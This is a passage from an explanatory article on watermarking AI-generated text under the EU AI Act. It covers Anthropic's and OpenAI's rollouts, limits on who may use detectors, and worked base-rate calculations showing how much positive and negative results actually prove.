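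The qualification "as far as technically feasible" matters a good deal for text. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the Commission, compared watermarks with metadata, logging, classifiers and marks in a model's weights, and found that no single method meets all of the law's requirements. None of them both survives editing and resists forgery.

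### Which text carries a mark

Anthropic marks text from supported models wherever it offers Claude, including through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. The company says it marks text outside the EU too because it does not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region". In September only its newest models carried the mark, but by early December it listed 19 models as marked, going back to Claude Opus 3.

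For six of the older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the mark may be missing if a developer changes the temperature or either of two related sampling settings. If Desyatirikov's second test changed any of these settings, a missing mark may explain why Haiku 4.5's answers barely changed in that test.

OpenAI chose a narrower rollout. On 5 October 2026 it announced that over the following weeks it would mark eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex, its programming assistant, for EU users on free and paid plans. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can switch the mark on for some models anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. Rijo notes that the company named neither the models nor the criteria for eligible text. OpenAI describes text watermarks as early technologies with significant limitations, and says it wants to learn from real use before going further.

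If only users in one region get marked text, unmarked text can still reach that region from elsewhere. An essay that ChatGPT writes for a user in Boston is normally unmarked, even if a newspaper in Berlin prints it. OpenAI may have to change this because, according to Garina, the Commission's draft guidelines apply the duties to providers outside the EU when people use the output inside it.

### Who can run a detector

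Most people who want to check a text for a watermark can't, because access to the detectors is restricted. Anthropic's detector is in private preview, and applications are open to regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, European civil society groups and some businesses that must check their own output. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations and decides case by case. It keeps its text detector off the public web because of the risk of missed marks and false positives, although anyone can use its tools for checking images and audio.

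These restrictions fit the Code. Providers must in principle offer detection free of charge, but according to the Portuguese law firm PLMJ, the Code reserves less reliable tools, such as watermark detection in free-form text, for specialists. Restricting access also makes it harder to edit a text repeatedly until the detector no longer flags it. But someone accused by a school or employer may be unable to repeat the test.

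Each company's detector also works only with its own key. Claude's detector doesn't detect a mark from Gemini or ChatGPT, so a journalist with an anonymous text would have to try one company after another. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, describes fact-checkers doing this with images today. The Code requires signatories to make their detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027. They could, for example, use a standard way of sending queries to the right detector or run a shared detector. Puccetti proposes a similar central service, run by a trusted authority, that would forward each text to all participating companies.

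### What a positive result shows

A positive result is evidence that the marked model chose many of the words, unless someone forged the mark. Anthropic says only that Claude may have generated or processed the text, and that the result is not fully conclusive.

A text watermark depends on who chose the words, not on who had the ideas. If a novelist writes a chapter in Polish and asks Claude to translate it, Claude chooses every English word, so the translation can carry as strong a mark as a story Claude made up. A student who takes an argument from Claude and writes it out in their own words hands in an essay with no mark.

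A detector's score also doesn't measure how much of a text a person wrote. Suppose the model chooses each token evenly between two options, and the detector uses Aaronson's score. A 100-token passage written entirely by the model then scores on average 5 standard deviations above unmarked text, and so does a 400-token passage of which a person wrote half. A low score may mean that a person did much of the writing or that the subject left the model little choice.

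A mark also does not settle who owns a text. After Anthropic's announcement, the chief executive of the AI company Writer claimed that the mark effectively treats everything Claude generates as Anthropic's property. Bergmann replies that neither American nor European law recognises an AI as an author for copyright. Anthropic says more directly that the mark does not indicate ownership or change users' rights under the company's terms.

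### How often a positive result is right

A false positive rate of 1% does not mean that a positive result is 99% certain. The rate describes what happens to unmarked texts, whereas a teacher with a flagged essay wants to know the chance that this essay is marked. That also depends on how common marked essays are. If π (pi) is the share of texts that carry the mark, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the chance that a positive result is right is

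π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

OpenAI's figures for 200-token psychology passages are *d* = 80% and *f* = 1%. The table applies them to 10,000 texts.

| | 20% of texts marked | 1% of texts marked |
|---|---|---|
| Marked texts | 2,000 | 100 |
| Marked texts the detector finds | 1,600 | 80 |
| Unmarked texts it wrongly flags | 80 | 99 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 95% | 45% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but the second has so many unmarked texts that even 1% of them outnumber the marked texts the detector finds.

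The relevant share is that of texts with this particular company's mark, which can be far lower than the share written by any AI. Half the students in an American class might use chatbots, but if nearly all of them use ChatGPT, where the mark is off by default, only 1% of the essays might carry Claude's mark. The second column would then apply to a teacher with access to Claude's detector. Anthropic writes that its key can be used to determine how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a text. By itself, the key can show only how unusual the score would be in unmarked text. Turning that into a probability requires an estimate of how common marked text is.

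Editing makes positive results less trustworthy as well as rarer, because it reduces correct detections but not false alarms. At the 17% detection rate that OpenAI measured after heavy synonym replacement, a positive result is right 81% of the time if 20% of texts are marked, but 15% of the time if 1% are marked.

A stricter threshold can make a positive result much more reliable. Suppose it lowered the false positive rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 60%. With 1% of texts marked, a positive result would then be right 86% of the time instead of 45%, but the detector would miss twice as many marked texts. That trade-off is usually worthwhile when the result could be used to accuse someone. It would also help if detectors reported how strong the evidence is. OpenAI's tool reports only whether it found a mark, so its users can't tell a score just above the threshold from one that would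 almost never occur by chance.

False alarms also add up when people run many tests. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of essays written without AI, a student who writes 20 such essays has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing one essay with several companies' detectors has the same effect. With six detectors at that rate, the chance that at least one flags an unmarked essay is 5.9%. If 20% of essays carry one of the six marks, a positive result is right about 77% of the time, compared with 95% for a single detector. A shared service like the one Puccetti proposes would therefore need a stricter threshold for each company's test, with a false positive rate of about 0.17%, to keep the overall rate at 1%.

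### Why a negative result shows little

Claude's text can test negative because it is short, because someone has edited it, or because an older model wrote it before Anthropic added the mark. Adding the mark to an old model does not mark text it has already written.

Text from other companies' models also tests negative. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its text tests negative too if the user leaves the mark out. Puccetti recommends putting the mark in the weights of such models, but this can't help with unmarked models people have already downloaded.

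Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 essays carry the mark, another 2,000 come from models whose text the detector can't recognise, and people wrote the remaining 6,000. At OpenAI's rates, the detector finds no mark in about 8,320 essays. AI wrote 2,380 of these, or 29%, compared with 40% of all the essays. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

Schools may get better evidence from logs than from watermark detectors. Puccetti expects them to rely increasingly on self-contained AI systems whose logs tutors can read. These logs record what a student asked for and received, which no watermark can do, but they cover only work done inside the system.

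### Objections from users and commentators

The announcement of Claude's mark provoked a backlash that Google's mark had not. Bergmann describes users who cancelled their subscriptions, removal tools that spread quickly online, and a widespread fear that a mark would disgrace anyone who had used AI. Google had used the same basic technique for two years, so people were probably reacting more to the announcement than to any change they could see in the text.

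Bergmann argues that the "scarlet letter" comparison fails because the mark is invisible and only Anthropic's tool can find it. That is some comfort, but schools and newspapers can apply to use the tool, and many writers fear being suspected by them. OpenAI's old worry about non-native speakers also still applies. Someone who writes in their own language and has Claude translate the result may have done all the thinking and still get a strong positive result.

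Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that the mark covers even proofreading. Article 50 of the Act, reprinted in Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input or its meaning. Yet Anthropic marks everything a supported model writes, because a model-level mark can't distinguish full drafts from minor corrections. Stan adds that a publisher, by contrast, can print an article written entirely by AI without a label if a named person takes editorial responsibility for it.

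This mismatch is real but has little practical effect on proofreading. The person who receives a corrected email can't see the watermark, unlike the label that publishers must sometimes show readers, and a detector is unlikely to find the mark in a few corrections. The objection is stronger for heavier editing and translation. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* gives the example of press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own press releases. The law doesn't define where assistance ends, and Garina expects authorities to decide such questions case by case.

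Text marks are largely ineffective against a careful person who wants to avoid detection, because that person can reword the text or use an unmarked model. Others consider the marks pointless for this reason. Anthropic replies that a text is arguably no longer AI-generated once someone has replaced every word. This doesn't answer the objection, because the rewriting can be done by another chatbot, and the text is then still AI-generated.

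Many people who misuse AI are not careful. Someone who fills a website with thousands of generated articles, or posts generated reviews through hundreds of accounts, may not bother to reword each one. If they don't, an investigator can combine the evidence from many texts. Suppose each review has 50 tokens, and each token is a choice between one word with a 90% chance and another with 10%. Under Aaronson's rule, a single review scores on average only 1.8 standard deviations above unmarked text, which is too little to show that it was watermarked. A hundred such reviews together score about 18 standard deviations above it, provided that they don't keep repeating the same phrases.

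Comments can add to this evidence only if they are marked, but the Code lets companies leave texts this short unmarked. Anthropic says it marks all text its supported models generate. A company that uses the exemption would gain little and give up one of the best uses of a watermark.

Base rates matter less when the aim is to measure a whole collection of texts. If the detector flags a share *h* of the texts, the share that are marked is about (*h* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*). For example, if OpenAI's detector flags 9% of a platform's posts, and *d* is 80% and *f* is 1% for those posts, about 10% are marked. The platform couldn't be sure about any one post, but it would know roughly how much of its content came from marked OpenAI models and whether that share was growing. The estimate would miss text from unmarked models, and operators who learn that platforms run such checks may switch to those models.
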